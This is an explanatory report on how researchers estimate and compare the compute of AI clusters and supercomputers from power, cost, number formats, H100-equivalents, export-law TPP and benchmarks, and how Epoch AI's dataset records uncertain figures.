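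The core count may also be wrong. TechRadar's *I think Microsoft Azure “Eagle” is probably the most important tech news* gave Eagle 1,123,200 cores, which would mean only 7,800 H100s, although the same article says 14,400. Eagle's benchmark speed of 561 petaflops rules out the lower number, because 7,800 chips would each have had to deliver 72 teraflops in 64-bit arithmetic, above the H100's peak of 67. With 14,400 chips, each delivered 39 teraflops.

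### Estimating from power

Most facilities are not on the Top500, but permits and news reports often give their electrical power. Epoch AI estimates a cluster's peak power with this formula:

Power = power per chip × number of chips × server overhead × PUE

The power per chip is the thermal design power (TDP) in the datasheet, 700 watts for the H100 SXM. The server overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.82, covers other equipment such as CPUs and network switches. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the facility's total power divided by the power of its computing equipment, so it accounts for cooling and conversion losses. Pilz and colleagues put it at 1.10 for AI data centres in 2025. Multiplying the three figures gives about 1,400 watts per H100, so one megawatt can run about 714 H100s, with a combined dense 16-bit peak of 0.71 exaflops.

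Researchers can also rearrange the formula to estimate the number of chips from the power. If Epoch AI knows a site's power but not its chips, it sometimes multiplies the power by the FLOP/s per watt of the chips it considers most likely. For sites several years away, it assumes that FLOP/s per watt will keep improving 1.26-fold a year.

The formula seems to work fairly well. It gives 40.07 megawatts for Frontier, the supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the US, compared with a reported 40. Pilz and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between reported and calculated power across their dataset, but a correlation across clusters of very different sizes can stay high even if some individual estimates are off by a factor of two.

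Several of the inputs are uncertain. Pilz and colleagues used an overhead of 2.03 in 2025, which Epoch AI later lowered to 1.82. The average PUE for all US data centres was 1.43 in 2023, and an ordinary building with some AI servers may be closer to that than to 1.10. A quoted power figure may also cover only the computing equipment. Depending on these choices, an H100 needs between about 1,270 and 2,030 watts. This 1.6-fold range is just narrow enough to distinguish FP16 from FP8.

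Top500 power figures need a further correction, because they give the average power during the benchmark rather than the peak. Pilz and colleagues found that peak power is, on average, about 1.5 times the reported figure. Without this correction, a researcher would underestimate the number of chips by about a third.

### Estimating from cost

Hardware cost is a weaker guide. Epoch AI multiplies the price of the chips by 1.64 for the rest of the server, 1.23 for the network between servers and 0.85 for a bulk discount. The Next Platform put the price of an H100 at $30,000 in February 2024. After these adjustments, that gives about $51,400 per chip, so Eos would have cost $237 million. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA EOS A Top 10 Supercomputer Shown* (2024) put the cost at "likely well over $200M". This is weak support, because neither figure comes from NVIDIA's accounts and NVIDIA does not pay retail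 prices for its own chips.

Frontier is a better test because it has a reported cost of $600 million, or $620 million in 2025 dollars. The formula gives $967 million. US national laboratories seem to get larger discounts than companies, which may explain the difference. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the true cost is within about a factor of three of their estimate in 90% of cases. That accuracy is enough to distinguish FP32 from the shorter formats, but not FP16 from FP8.

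Independent figures for either check are also scarce. Epoch AI lists a reported power figure for 80 of its 482 clusters and a reported cost for 28. It fills the gaps in its main power and cost fields with values calculated from the chips, so those values can't be used to check the chip count.

### Guessing from custom

Without other evidence, a researcher can assume the format the owner normally used at the time. For NVIDIA systems with H100-generation chips, "AI performance" has tended to mean sparse FP8, as with Eos and the Los Alamos machine Venado. But the phrase has no fixed meaning. Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia announces Eos supercomputer, world's fastest AI supercomputer* compares the planned Eos with Perlmutter, a US Department of Energy machine with 6,159 A100s and "four exaflops of AI performance". That is 0.65 petaflops per chip, about half the A100's sparse INT8 rate.

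In dense 16-bit arithmetic, Eos reaches 4.56 exaflops and Perlmutter 1.92, so Eos is about 2.4 times as powerful. Comparing the two totals directly would overstate the ratio as 4.5.

The precision used for published figures also changes with each chip generation. 3DTested's *Microsoft deploys world's first 'supercomputer-scale' GB300 NVL72 Azure cluster* reports 92.1 exaflops for a cluster of 4,608 GB300 chips, a Blackwell model. That is five times the total for Eos, which has the same number of chips. The figure is labelled FP4, and without that label a reader who expected FP8 would overestimate the cluster's performance. The exact chip count has weaker support, because Buck's *Microsoft Azure Unveils World’s First NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 Supercomputing Cluster for OpenAI*, on NVIDIA's blog, gives only "over 4,600".

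### A site with no chip and no format

Suppose an operator announces in 2025 that its new data centre has "2 EFLOPS of AI compute" and publishes nothing else. Researchers find announcements like this among the hardest to use. The table shows what the claim would mean if the chips were H100s or A100s. The power estimates use a PUE of 1.10 and, from Epoch AI, an overhead of 1.82 and the A100's TDP of 400 watts. The costs assume $30,000 per H100.

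| Format behind "2 EFLOPS" | H100s | Power with H100s | Cost with H100s | A100s | Power with A100s | Dense 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 29,900 | 42 MW | $1.5 billion | 102,600 | 82 MW | about 30 exaflops |
| Dense FP16 | 2,020 | 2.8 MW | $104 million | 6,410 | 5.1 MW | 2 exaflops |
| Dense 8-bit, or sparse FP16 | 1,010 | 1.4 MW | $52 million | 3,210 | 2.6 MW | 1 exaflop |
| Sparse 8-bit | 505 | 0.7 MW | $26 million | 1,600 | 1.3 MW | 0.5 exaflops |

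The implied number of H100s varies by a factor of 59 depending on the format. FP32 is the easiest to rule out because it implies a centre with 29,900 H100s, which would cost around $1.5 billion and have about 15% as many chips as xAI's Colossus, the largest known cluster in March 2025. A project of that size would probably have attracted other reports, but their absence isn't proof, and it is weaker evidence if the owner is secretive.

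Suppose a building permit gives the site 3 megawatts. If the chips are H100s, the formula gives about 2,140 of them, close to the 2,020 needed for dense FP16. With the less favourable overheads described above, 3 megawatts could support about 1,500 to 2,400 H100s. Even the lower end is about one and a half times the FP8 count of 1,010.

However, a permit shows how much power a site may use, and owners often leave room to expand. The site cannot run 29,900 H100s on 3 megawatts, which rules out FP32. It could run 1,010 H100s and leave half the building empty, so FP8 remains possible. A power figure therefore sets a firm upper limit on the number of chips but gives only weak evidence about the lower counts. A report that the site actually draws 2.8 megawatts at peak would be much stronger evidence against FP8.

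The bigger problem is that the chips may not be H100s. A site with 3,210 A100s would need 2.6 megawatts, almost the same as one with 2,020 H100s. The dense 16-bit peak would be 1 exaflop with the A100s, making "2 EFLOPS" an 8-bit or sparse figure, and 2 exaflops with the H100s. The A100 site would cost $82 million at Epoch AI's listed price of $15,000 per chip, and the H100 site $104 million. Those costs are too close to tell the sites apart using a method that can be off by up to a factor of three.

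Other details might help identify the chip. If the site had opened in 2021, before NVIDIA announced the H100, the A100 would be the better guess. A tender for about 250 eight-chip servers would fit 2,020 H100s and rule out A100s unless the figure was for sparse 8-bit, which would need about 200 servers. Without such a detail, a researcher should record a range of 1 to 2 exaflops in 16-bit and treat any single value as an assumption.

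### Where the inference fails

When a facility's figure fits two formats on the same chip, the compute estimate is the same for both. Perlmutter's 0.65 petaflops per chip is close to 0.624, which is both the A100's sparse FP16 rate and its dense INT8 rate. The figure alone is not enough to tell which one the owner meant, but both imply the same number of chips, so the dense 16-bit peak is 1.92 exaflops in either case. The estimate does change when the uncertainty is between different chips, as in the choice between H100s and A100s at 3 megawatts.

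Mixed chip types can make a total appear to match the wrong precision. For example, a site with 1,000 A100s and 1,000 H100s might quote its dense FP16 total, 1.3 exaflops. If a news article mentions "2,000 A100s and newer chips", a researcher who treats them all as A100s would get 0.65 petaflops per chip. That matches Perlmutter's figure, so the researcher would conclude that the total was sparse FP16 or INT8 and put the dense 16-bit peak at 0.62 exaflops, less than half the true value. Multiplying each type's count by its own rate and adding the results avoids this error, but it requires a separate count for each type. Epoch AI lists a secondary chip type for only 16 of its 482 clusters. Most sites may have only one type, but a second type may also go unreported.

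Some mixtures of chips don't complicate the calculation. Colossus probably had 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s in early 2025, but the H200 has the same peak rates as the H100 and differs in having more memory.

Planned phases cause a similar error, which is harder to spot because owners often build in equal stages. Suppose the 2-exaflop centre has installed 1,010 H100s and plans to add another 1,010, and its announcement gives the dense FP16 total for both phases. A researcher who divides 2 exaflops by the 1,010 installed chips gets 1.98 petaflops per chip, which matches dense FP8. The inferred format is wrong, although it gives the correct 16-bit peak of 1 exaflop for the installed chips. If the researcher then assumed that the owner also quotes FP8 for its other sites, their 16-bit peaks would come out at half the true value. Epoch AI marks clusters as planned or existing, and counts one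 as existing if it believes that more than 80% of the GPUs are available. These labels help only if the source makes clear which phases its total covers.

Chinese chips are harder to test because their published specifications are often incomplete, and some makers give one rate without its format. For example, a centre might quote 2.5 exaflops for 5,000 domestic chips that the maker lists at 500 trillion operations per second each. The two figures match, but the format is still unknown. The 16-bit peak could be 2.5 exaflops, or 1.25 if the maker's rate is for INT8 and the chip runs half as fast in 16-bit. A second document that lists the chip's supported formats may identify the right one, as it did for the V100.

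The power method also often fails for these chips because Epoch AI could not find the TDP of some of them. Even a Chinese site that names NVIDIA as its supplier may be using the weaker H20. Pilz and colleagues put the H20's computing power at about one-seventh of the H100's, so a site with 2 exaflops of dense FP16 compute would need around 14,000 H20s instead of 2,020 H100s.

Outsiders cannot repeat the test on Epoch AI's public records of Chinese clusters, because Epoch rounds their numbers to one significant figure. A cluster listed with 2 exaflops and 2,000 chips could have from 0.6 to 1.67 petaflops per chip. That range includes the H100's dense FP16 rate and the A100's INT8 rates with and without sparsity.

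## Converting facilities to a common unit

Researchers who want to compare facilities, or add them up into a national total, have to express every facility's compute in the same unit. They can use speed in one fixed number format, speed in each chip's fastest format, H100 equivalents, a measure from US export law or a measured benchmark speed. The choice affects how large a facility looks, and sometimes which of two facilities looks larger.

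### One fixed precision

The 16-bit OP/s field in Epoch AI's database uses the same format length for every cluster:

16-bit OP/s = number of chips × dense 16-bit peak per chip

Frontier, the Oak Ridge supercomputer, has 37,632 AMD MI250X chips. Each has a 16-bit peak of 383 teraflops, so their combined peak is 1.44 × 10^19 OP/s, or 14.4 exaflops.

Pilz and colleagues use 16-bit performance for their growth trends and forecasts. Training formats changed during the years they studied, 2019 to early 2025, so no single format suits the whole period. Using each chip's fastest format would have made clusters with 8-bit support in the early 2020s look more powerful than they were in practice, because few developers trained in 8-bit then. It would also have made the forecasts assume that developers will keep moving to shorter formats, which Pilz and colleagues did not want to predict. The 16-bit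 unit also covers most of their data, since 92% of the systems in their analysis support 16-bit arithmetic.

A 16-bit figure leaves out any speed gained from shorter formats. Replacing an A100 that trains in BF16 with an H100 that trains in FP8 raises the peak rate from 312 to 1,979 teraflops, a factor of 6.3. If both chips are measured at 16-bit precision, the factor is only 3.2. The real gain probably lies between the two, since part of an FP8 training run still uses longer formats.

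A total labelled with its precision also can't be converted to 16-bit unless the chip is known. "4 exaflops in FP8" means 2 exaflops in 16-bit if the chips are H100s, but 4 exaflops if they are MI250Xs, because Epoch AI lists the same 8-bit and 16-bit peak for Frontier, which uses MI250Xs.

### The highest available rate

Max OP/s avoids choosing one format for everyone:

Max OP/s = the highest of a cluster's 32-bit, 16-bit and 8-bit peaks

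Pilz and colleagues include a system in their dataset if it has at least 1% of the Max OP/s of the leading system at the time. This rule can admit systems with no 16-bit figure. Epoch AI's current database has a Max OP/s value for 460 of 482 clusters and a 16-bit value for 442.

The unit sometimes determines whether a system qualifies for inclusion. Colossus, with 200,000 H100s and H200s, set the threshold in March 2025. Summit, the leading machine of 2019, has 27,648 V100s, which deliver 3.5 exaflops in 16-bit. A copy of Summit opened in March 2025 would have had 1.7% of Colossus's 16-bit performance but only 0.9% of its Max OP/s, and the second figure would have excluded it. The percentages differ because the H100 runs twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit, while the V100's tensor cores have no 8-bit mode.

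Using max OP/s instead of 16-bit performance can also reverse a ranking. Epoch AI ranks Frontier second in the world when it opened in 2022, with 92% of the performance of a Microsoft cluster on which OpenAI probably trained GPT-4. This puts the Microsoft cluster at 1.56 × 10^19 OP/s, exactly the dense INT8 peak of 25,000 A100s. If the cluster used those chips, its 16-bit peak was 7.8 exaflops, and Frontier's was 1.8 times as high. The 16-bit comparison is probably the better guide to training in 2022, for the reason Pilz and colleagues give about early 8-bit hardware. Neither comparison reflects how easily developers could use the two machines.

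### Growth rates in each unit

Pilz and colleagues calculated yearly growth in all three units to see how much the choice of unit mattered. The table covers the leading systems between 2019 and March 2025, defined as those that ranked in the top ten when they opened.

| Yearly growth, leading systems | 16-bit OP/s | 8-bit OP/s | Max OP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance, all owners | 2.54× | 2.60× | 2.55× |
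| Number of chips, all owners | 1.60× | 1.69× | 1.46× |
| Performance per chip, all owners | 1.60× | 1.54× | 1.77× |
| Performance, private owners | 2.69× | 3.17× | 3.00× |
| Number of chips, private owners | 1.82× | 2.14× | 1.83× |
| Performance per chip, private owners | 1.50× | 1.48× | 1.65× |

The three rates for all owners are almost identical, and Pilz and colleagues took this as support for using 16-bit by default. But the agreement is partly a coincidence, because performance per chip grew faster in Max OP/s than in 16-bit while the number of chips grew more slowly, and the two differences cancel out. The number of chips can differ between columns only because each unit puts a slightly different set of machines in the top ten.

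The performance of private systems, which matter most for frontier AI, grew by a factor of 2.69 a year in 16-bit and 3.00 a year in Max OP/s. The number of chips grew equally fast in both calculations, so the gap comes from the speed of each chip. Over a little more than six years, it compounds to a factor of about two, as expected if companies moved from V100s, which run no faster in 8-bit, to H100s, which run twice as fast. The 90% confidence intervals overlap (2.47 to 2.92 in 16-bit, 2.76 to 3.27 in Max OP/s), but the two calculations use many of the same machines, so the overlap is weak evidence that the difference is due to chance.

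A company can make the switch to 8-bit only once. Extending both private rates to June 2030 would widen the gap by another factor of 1.8, which assumes that companies will gain almost as much again from even shorter formats. They may well, but the Max OP/s trend from 2019 to 2025 isn't evidence that they will.

The 8-bit rate of 3.17 for private systems has a different cause. Performance per chip grew no faster in 8-bit than in 16-bit, but the number of chips grew much faster. Pilz and colleagues start the 8-bit trend in July 2021, once 50 systems in their dataset supported the format, so it leaves out 2019 and 2020 and is not directly comparable with the other two.

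These differences also affect the paper's finding that company clusters kept pace with the largest training runs. Pilz and colleagues estimated the performance each run needed by dividing its total operations by its duration and assuming that it used 40% of the peak. They compared this with the Max OP/s of company systems because Epoch AI's database of AI models doesn't record training precision. The required performance grew by a factor of 3.4 a year and that of the leading systems by 3.0, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.18). If they had used the 16-bit growth rate of 2.69 for the leading systems, the gap would have been about twice as wide and the finding would have looked weaker.

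### H100-equivalents

People outside the field find exaflops hard to picture, so analysts often express a facility as a number of H100s. Epoch AI calculates this from Max OP/s:

H100-equivalents = Max OP/s ÷ the H100's dense FP8 peak (1.979 × 10^15)

Frontier's 1.44 × 10^19 OP/s gives 7,283 H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match Frontier if both ran in their fastest format up to 8 bits. Frontier's MI250X GPUs are no faster in 8-bit than in 16-bit, so this calculation in effect divides Frontier's 16-bit rate by the H100's 8-bit rate. Dividing by the H100's 16-bit rate gives about 14,600, the number of H100s that would match Frontier in 16-bit training.

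Epoch AI warns that the unit "isn't a well defined measurement" and that readers should treat it as a rough sense of size. It considers the unit fairly good for comparing clusters built since about 2021 and less meaningful for older ones. This is because the A100 and the H100 both have twice the peak speed in 8-bit as in 16-bit, so 1,000 A100s are worth 315 H100s in either format. The V100 doesn't gain speed in 8-bit, so 1,000 V100s are worth 126 H100s in 16-bit but 63 under Epoch AI's formula.

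Missing data can cause the same error for a modern cluster. Epoch AI lists an 8-bit value for only 237 of its 482 clusters. If a site has 2,020 H100s but the only public information is that it has 2 exaflops in FP16, its Max OP/s would also be 2 exaflops unless someone estimated the 8-bit rate. The formula would then give 1,010 H100-equivalents, half the real number. An identical site whose chip type was public would look twice as large.

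In their 2025 comparison of countries, Pilz and colleagues use a chip's rate at the lowest precision it supports, down to 8-bit, whereas the current database uses the chip's highest rate. The two rules usually give the same result, but a chip like the Quadro GV100 runs INT8 at half its FP16 speed, so the 2025 rule would give it half as many H100-equivalents.

Clusters rated "equivalent" by their peak performance may also differ in how useful they are for training large models. Pilz and colleagues cite an assessment by the research firm SemiAnalysis that AMD's MI300X is less useful than the H100 for large-scale training, despite its higher theoretical performance, because its software is less mature. They expect the same problem with Chinese chips. A cluster may also have too little networking to train large models efficiently, though they note that owners can fix this for about 10–20% of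 the cluster's cost.

Despite these problems, the H100-equivalent has become common in news coverage. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) cites an Epoch AI figure from November 2026 that puts the largest known AI data centres at a combined 15.8 million H100-equivalents. The two biggest, Colossus 2 and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, account for 2,120,369 of these. The unit gives only a rough sense of size, so seven digits are far too precise. To convert the 15.8 million back into exaflops, a reader also has to know which H100 rate the calculation used, since the total is about 31,000 exaflops at the FP8 rate and 15,600 at the FP16 rate.

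### Total processing performance

US export law weights each operation by its length. The Commerce Control List, which sets out the goods that need an export licence, defines a chip's total processing performance as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. Datasheets count the multiplication and the addition separately, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the datasheet rate in teraflops. The law uses dense rates, and if a chip's formats give different results, the highest one counts. Multiplying the H100's rate by the format's bit length gives about 15,800 in both FP16 (989 × 16) and FP8 (1,979 × 8).

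The Commerce Department adopted this formula in October 2023. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls into the most tightly controlled category, and a chip with a lower TPP can too if its performance is high enough for its area. The A100 is just above the threshold, with a TPP of 4,992. In January 2026 the department kept the formula but eased its policy on sales to China. It now considers licences case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies, since it has the same peak rates as the H100.

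The law applies TPP to single chips, but researchers can multiply it by the number of chips to measure a facility. Frontier's total TPP is 231 million, or about 14,600 H100s. The 16-bit comparison gives the same result, because the MI250X has its highest TPP in FP16 and the H100 has the same TPP in FP16 and FP8. TPP therefore avoids the halving that Epoch AI's formula produces for chips without a fast 8-bit mode.

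By convention, TPP counts an 8-bit operation as exactly half a 16-bit one, without measuring how useful either is. Converting to TPP also leaves a factor-of-two uncertainty when the format could be either FP16 or FP8. An unlabelled total of 2 exaflops is 32 million TPP if it was in FP16 and 16 million if it was in FP8.

### Measured speeds

Benchmarks replace the theoretical peak with a timed run. HPL, the Top500 benchmark, times how long a machine takes to solve n linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic, and the score is approximately:

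HPL speed = (2/3 × n³) ÷ running time

China's LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen, which ranked first on the Top500 list in June 2026, solved 37.6 million equations, according to *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026). Solving them takes about 3.6 × 10^22 operations, so at its score of 2.198 exaflops the run would have lasted around four and a half hours.

HPL-MxP, the mixed-precision version, lets the machine do most of the arithmetic in a shorter number format. The *Rules*, written when the benchmark was called HPL-AI, require the machine to factorise the matrix in low precision, which gives an approximate solution. The machine then improves this solution step by step in 64-bit arithmetic until it is as accurate as an HPL result. *HPL-MxP Benchmark* (2025) presents this as a way to test modern accelerators while keeping a connection to HPL and the large machines that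 run it.

The HPL-MxP score depends heavily on the number format used in the first stage. According to the *HPL-MxP* reference page on Glenn Lockwood's website, using FP8 instead of FP16 roughly doubles the score for the same problem solved to the same accuracy. FP8 results began to appear around the SC25 supercomputing conference in November 2025 and made the rankings meaningless, so the organisers changed the rules to require at least FP16. The page also criticises the benchmark for not separating machines that are fast at 64-bit work from those that are only much faster in low precision.

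HPL and HPL-MxP rank LineShine very differently. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) gives the June results below.

| System | HPL (exaflops) | HPL-MxP (exaflops) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2.198 (1st) | 7.92 (4th) | 3.6× |
| El Capitan | 1.809 (2nd) | 16.7 (1st) | 9.2× |
| Frontier | 1.353 (3rd) | 11.4 (3rd) | 8.4× |
| Aurora | 1.012 (4th) | 11.6 (2nd) | 11.5× |

TOP500 attributes LineShine's small increase to its CPU-only design, which has no separate low-precision accelerators. Dongarra's figures explain it more exactly. LineShine's theoretical peak is 11 exaflops in FP16, four times its FP64 peak of 2.7 exaflops, and he reports that its HPL-MxP run used FP16, so the increase could not have been much above fourfold. LineShine reached 72% of its FP16 peak on HPL-MxP and 80% of its FP64 peak on HPL.

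Multiplying LineShine's HPL score by El Capitan's ratio of HPL-MxP to HPL would have predicted 20.2 exaflops on HPL-MxP, more than two and a half times the real result. SoftBank's CHIE-4 had the highest ratio on the list, 24.4, which would have given 54 exaflops.

Benchmarks also cover too few AI data centres to serve as a common unit. TOP500 (2026) recorded only 27 new systems in November 2026, the fewest ever, and no change in the top ten. The whole list totals 19.57 exaflops on HPL, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). Microsoft's Eagle, with 14,400 H100s, averages 39 teraflops per chip on that benchmark. At that rate, all 500 machines match about 500,000 H100s, around 3% of the 15.8 million that Epoch AI attributes to the largest AI sites.

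### Two machines in every unit

The table uses Frontier and LineShine to show how the units interact. It converts each machine into H100s by dividing its performance by the H100's rate in the same unit. That rate is Eagle's 39 teraflops per chip for HPL and the general-core rate of 67 teraflops for 32-bit. The LineShine peaks come from Dongarra.

| Unit | Frontier | LineShine | Frontier in H100s | LineShine in H100s |
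|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPL (measured, 64-bit) | 1.353 exaflops | 2.198 exaflops | 34,700 | 56,400 |
| 32-bit peak | 3.6 exaflops | 5.4 exaflops | 53,700 | 80,600 |
| 16-bit peak | 14.4 exaflops | 11 exaflops | 14,600 | 11,100 |
| Max OP/s (8-bit for LineShine) | 14.4 exaflops | 40.2 exaflops | 7,280 | 20,300 |
| TPP | 231 million | 322 million | 14,600 | 20,300 |

Frontier is equivalent to between 7,280 and 53,700 H100s, and LineShine to between 11,100 and 80,600, depending on the measure. Frontier is larger in 16-bit and on HPL-MxP, and LineShine is larger in every other row. In Max OP/s, LineShine is almost three times as large as Frontier, because its processors run INT8 nearly four times as fast as FP16. Going from FP16 to INT8 doubles the H100's speed but adds nothing on Frontier's MI250X, so no single factor could convert 8-bit totals to 16-bit for all three chips.

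The 16-bit row seems the most useful for comparing the two as AI training machines. Frontier's measured lead on HPL-MxP (1.4 times) is close to its lead in 16-bit peak (1.3 times), which supports this choice. LineShine's INT8 peak would matter for running models converted to integers, but INT8 has not usually been used for training.

Even a well-documented machine's peak performance figures are uncertain by several per cent. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* lists 20,480 nodes for LineShine, while Dongarra's comparison table lists 22,680. The higher number is probably right, because the Top500's count of 13,789,440 cores, at 608 per node, gives exactly 22,680 nodes. But at Dongarra's rate of 1,920 trillion INT8 operations per second per node, 22,680 nodes would reach 43.5 exaflops, 8% more than the total he lists.

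### Rules that stop at 8 bits

Pilz and colleagues limited Max OP/s to 32, 16 and 8 bits because developers used these formats for training between 2019 and 2025. Newer hardware is also built for 4-bit arithmetic. Lux, a US Department of Energy machine with over 4,000 of AMD's MI355X chips, peaks at 20 exaflops in FP8 and 40 in FP4, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026). Epoch AI's formula would count only the 20 exaflops, not the additional speed in FP4, and give about 10,100 H100-equivalents.

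Adding 4-bit rates to Max OP/s would double Lux to 20,200 H100-equivalents, provided that the divisor stayed at the H100's FP8 rate. It would also change estimates for older systems. An A100 would rise from 0.32 to 0.63 of an H100, because its dense INT4 rate is 1,248 trillion operations per second and NVIDIA's H100 page lists no 4-bit rate. However, hardly anyone trained large models in INT4 when A100s were the leading chips. Pilz and colleagues made the same objection to using 8-bit rates for the early 2020s.

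The argument for including FP4 is stronger than it was for INT4, since NVIDIA has now trained a 550-billion-parameter model in its NVFP4 format. Leaving FP4 out also understates some chips more than others. FP4 runs at twice the FP8 rate on the Blackwell chips in the GB200 and three times the FP8 rate on those in the GB300, so a GB300 cluster could do 50% more 4-bit operations per second than a GB200 cluster with the same Max OP/s.

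TPP already covers 4-bit formats, because halving the bit length cancels out a doubling of speed. Lux, for example, has the same total TPP, 160 million, in FP8 and FP4. The GB300 is an exception. Its FP4 rate is six times its BF16 rate at a quarter of the bit length, so its TPP is 50% higher in FP4 than in BF16. The legal definition uses the highest value.

A fixed 16-bit unit and the current HPL-MxP rules both exclude FP4. This keeps them stable over time but makes them less relevant as developers move away from 16-bit. The most practical approach is probably to keep a separate figure for each format, as Epoch AI already does for 32, 16 and 8 bits, and to add one for 4 bits instead of including it in Max OP/s.

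### Memory bandwidth and inference

All the units so far count arithmetic, which is a poor guide to a site's capacity for inference, or running finished models for users. Pilz and colleagues point to NVIDIA's H20, which has about one-seventh of the H100's computing power but matches it on some inference work. They recommend measuring inference capacity by memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that a chip can read from its memory.

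The reason is that a language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip must read the model's weights from memory. For a single user, the speed limit is roughly:

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights

A model with 70 billion weights of 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes, all of which must be read from memory to generate each token. NVIDIA rates the H100's memory at 3.35 terabytes per second, which allows about 48 tokens per second, and the H20's at 4 terabytes per second, which allows 57. Each token also needs about 140 billion operations, so the H100's arithmetic units could produce 14,000 tokens per second in FP8 and the H20's about 2,000. Both chips therefore spend nearly all their time reading memory, and the H20 is slightly faster.

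Serving many users at once changes the result, because the chip can read the weights once and use them for everyone in the batch. In this simplified example, the H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 35 simultaneous users, and the H100 overtakes it at just over 40. Reading a long prompt also depends more on arithmetic speed, since the chip can process many of its tokens together. A site's FLOP/s therefore matters more for inference when each chip serves many users and prompts are long, but outsiders rarely know either.

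Measured by memory bandwidth, LineShine is equivalent to about 54,000 H100s, nearly five times its equivalent at 16-bit precision. Dongarra puts the bandwidth of each of its 45,360 processors at about 4 terabytes per second. But each processor has only 32 gigabytes of this fast memory, compared with 80 on an H100, so a 70-gigabyte model would have to be split across three of them.

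## Recording and flagging uncertain figures

Some quoted compute totals still fit several number formats after every check. Database builders can leave such a value blank, assume a format, store a range, label the value as uncertain or drop the facility. Each choice gives a different total across all facilities.

### What each choice does to a sum

The table shows the dense 16-bit peaks, in exaflops, of three invented sites under each choice. Site A's owner announces 10 exaflops in FP8 from 5,050 H100s. Site B's owner announces "4 exaflops of AI performance" from H100s but gives no chip count. Site C opened in 2023, and the only public information is a news report of "6 exaflops" that names neither the chip nor the format. For Site C, the table assumes a chip with the same ratios between formats as the H100.

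| Choice | Site A | Site B | Site C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the quoted numbers | 10 | 4 | 6 | 20 |
| Leave unknown values blank | 5 | blank | blank | 5 |
| Assume dense FP16 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 15 |
| Assume dense 8-bit | 5 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Store the full range | 5 | 1 to 4 | 1.5 to 89 | 7.5 to 98 |
| Drop uncertain sites | 5 | dropped | dropped | 5 |

Blank cells always lower the total, because a spreadsheet sum treats them as zero. Removing those sites gives the same total but also hides that they exist. If the cells are left blank, readers can at least see that only one site in three has a value.

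If the database assumes a format for unlabelled figures, it can include every site in the total, but the errors are all in the same direction. For example, if it treats every unlabelled figure as dense FP16, it overstates the compute of each site that actually quoted an 8-bit or sparse figure, and adding more sites does not cancel the error.

The full range is safe but too wide to be useful. The top end of 98 exaflops is correct only if Site C quoted an FP32 figure and Site B a dense FP16 one. A label such as "uncertain" affects the total only if the person adding up the figures uses it, for example to publish a second total without the labelled sites.

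### Blank cells in Epoch AI's dataset

Epoch AI's *Data on GPU clusters* (2025), a public download updated daily, combines several of these choices. The table shows how many of the 482 clusters in Epoch AI's June 2026 field list have a value in the most relevant fields.

| Field | Clusters with a value | Share | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max OP/s | 460 | 95% | 22 |
| 16-bit OP/s | 442 | 92% | 40 |
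| 32-bit OP/s | 397 | 82% | 85 |
| 8-bit OP/s | 237 | 49% | 245 |
| Chip type (primary) | 283 | 59% | 199 |
| Certainty | 482 | 100% | 0 |
| Certainty Note | 64 | 13% | 418 |
| Quote | 283 | 59% | 199 |
| Note | 88 | 18% | 394 |

An 8-bit cell may be blank for several reasons. The chip may lack a fast 8-bit mode, as the V100 does. The source may have given a total only in another format, or without stating the format. Or the chip's maker may not publish an 8-bit rate, so Epoch AI can't calculate a total from the chip count.

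These cases need different treatment in a sum. Counting a V100 cluster as zero causes little error because it adds little 8-bit performance, but a cluster with an unreported rate could be one of the largest in the dataset. The field list has no code that separates the two. Pilz and colleagues do explain the blank Max OP/s values in their analysis, saying that they either had no performance data for the cluster or found only a 64-bit figure.

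Totals in different formats also cover different clusters. At least 18 clusters count towards a Max OP/s total but are missing from a 16-bit one. An 8-bit total covers 237 clusters and a 16-bit total covers 442, so the 8-bit total could be lower even if every chip ran at least as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit.

### No published rule for unlabelled totals

Epoch AI has published no rule for entering a compute total reported without a precision. When details are missing, its staff estimate them, explain their reasoning in the Note field and lower the Certainty rating "as warranted". The documentation's example is sites whose power is public but whose chips are not. Pilz and colleagues describe the same approach for vague chip counts such as "thousands of" GPUs, but they do not explain how they converted Chinese totals reported without a precision.

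The dataset's structure makes it hard to work out the rule from the records. Epoch AI keeps reported and calculated values in separate fields for power and for cost, but not for performance. It explains that some performance values come from owners or news reports and that the rest are chip counts multiplied by chip rates. A user who sees 2 exaflops in the 16-bit field cannot tell whether it was calculated from 2,020 H100s or copied from a press release, in which case it might also include sparsity.

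At least 159 clusters have a 16-bit value but no public chip type. Some of them are probably Chinese clusters whose chips Epoch AI knows but does not publish. For the others, the simplest explanation is that someone treated an unlabelled total as a 16-bit figure, but the public data can't confirm this.

Errors from undisclosed precision probably have little effect on the world total. Pilz and colleagues estimate that clusters with a chip count but no chip type make up 4% of the 16-bit performance in their dataset. If all of those values were double the true figures, the world total would be about 2% too high. Clusters with neither a chip type nor a count would add to the error. The effect could be much larger for China, because Chinese clusters are especially likely to lack a chip type.

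Epoch AI does have a published rule in its separate database of AI models, which estimates how many operations it took to train each one. If a developer doesn't report the training format, Epoch AI often guesses it from the date and the type of developer, and it notes that models trained before 2019 typically used FP32. Its worked example is ImageGPT, an image model from OpenAI that took about 2,500 days of V100 time in 2020. Epoch AI assumed FP16, because a major company trained the model, and that the chips ran at 30% of their peak:

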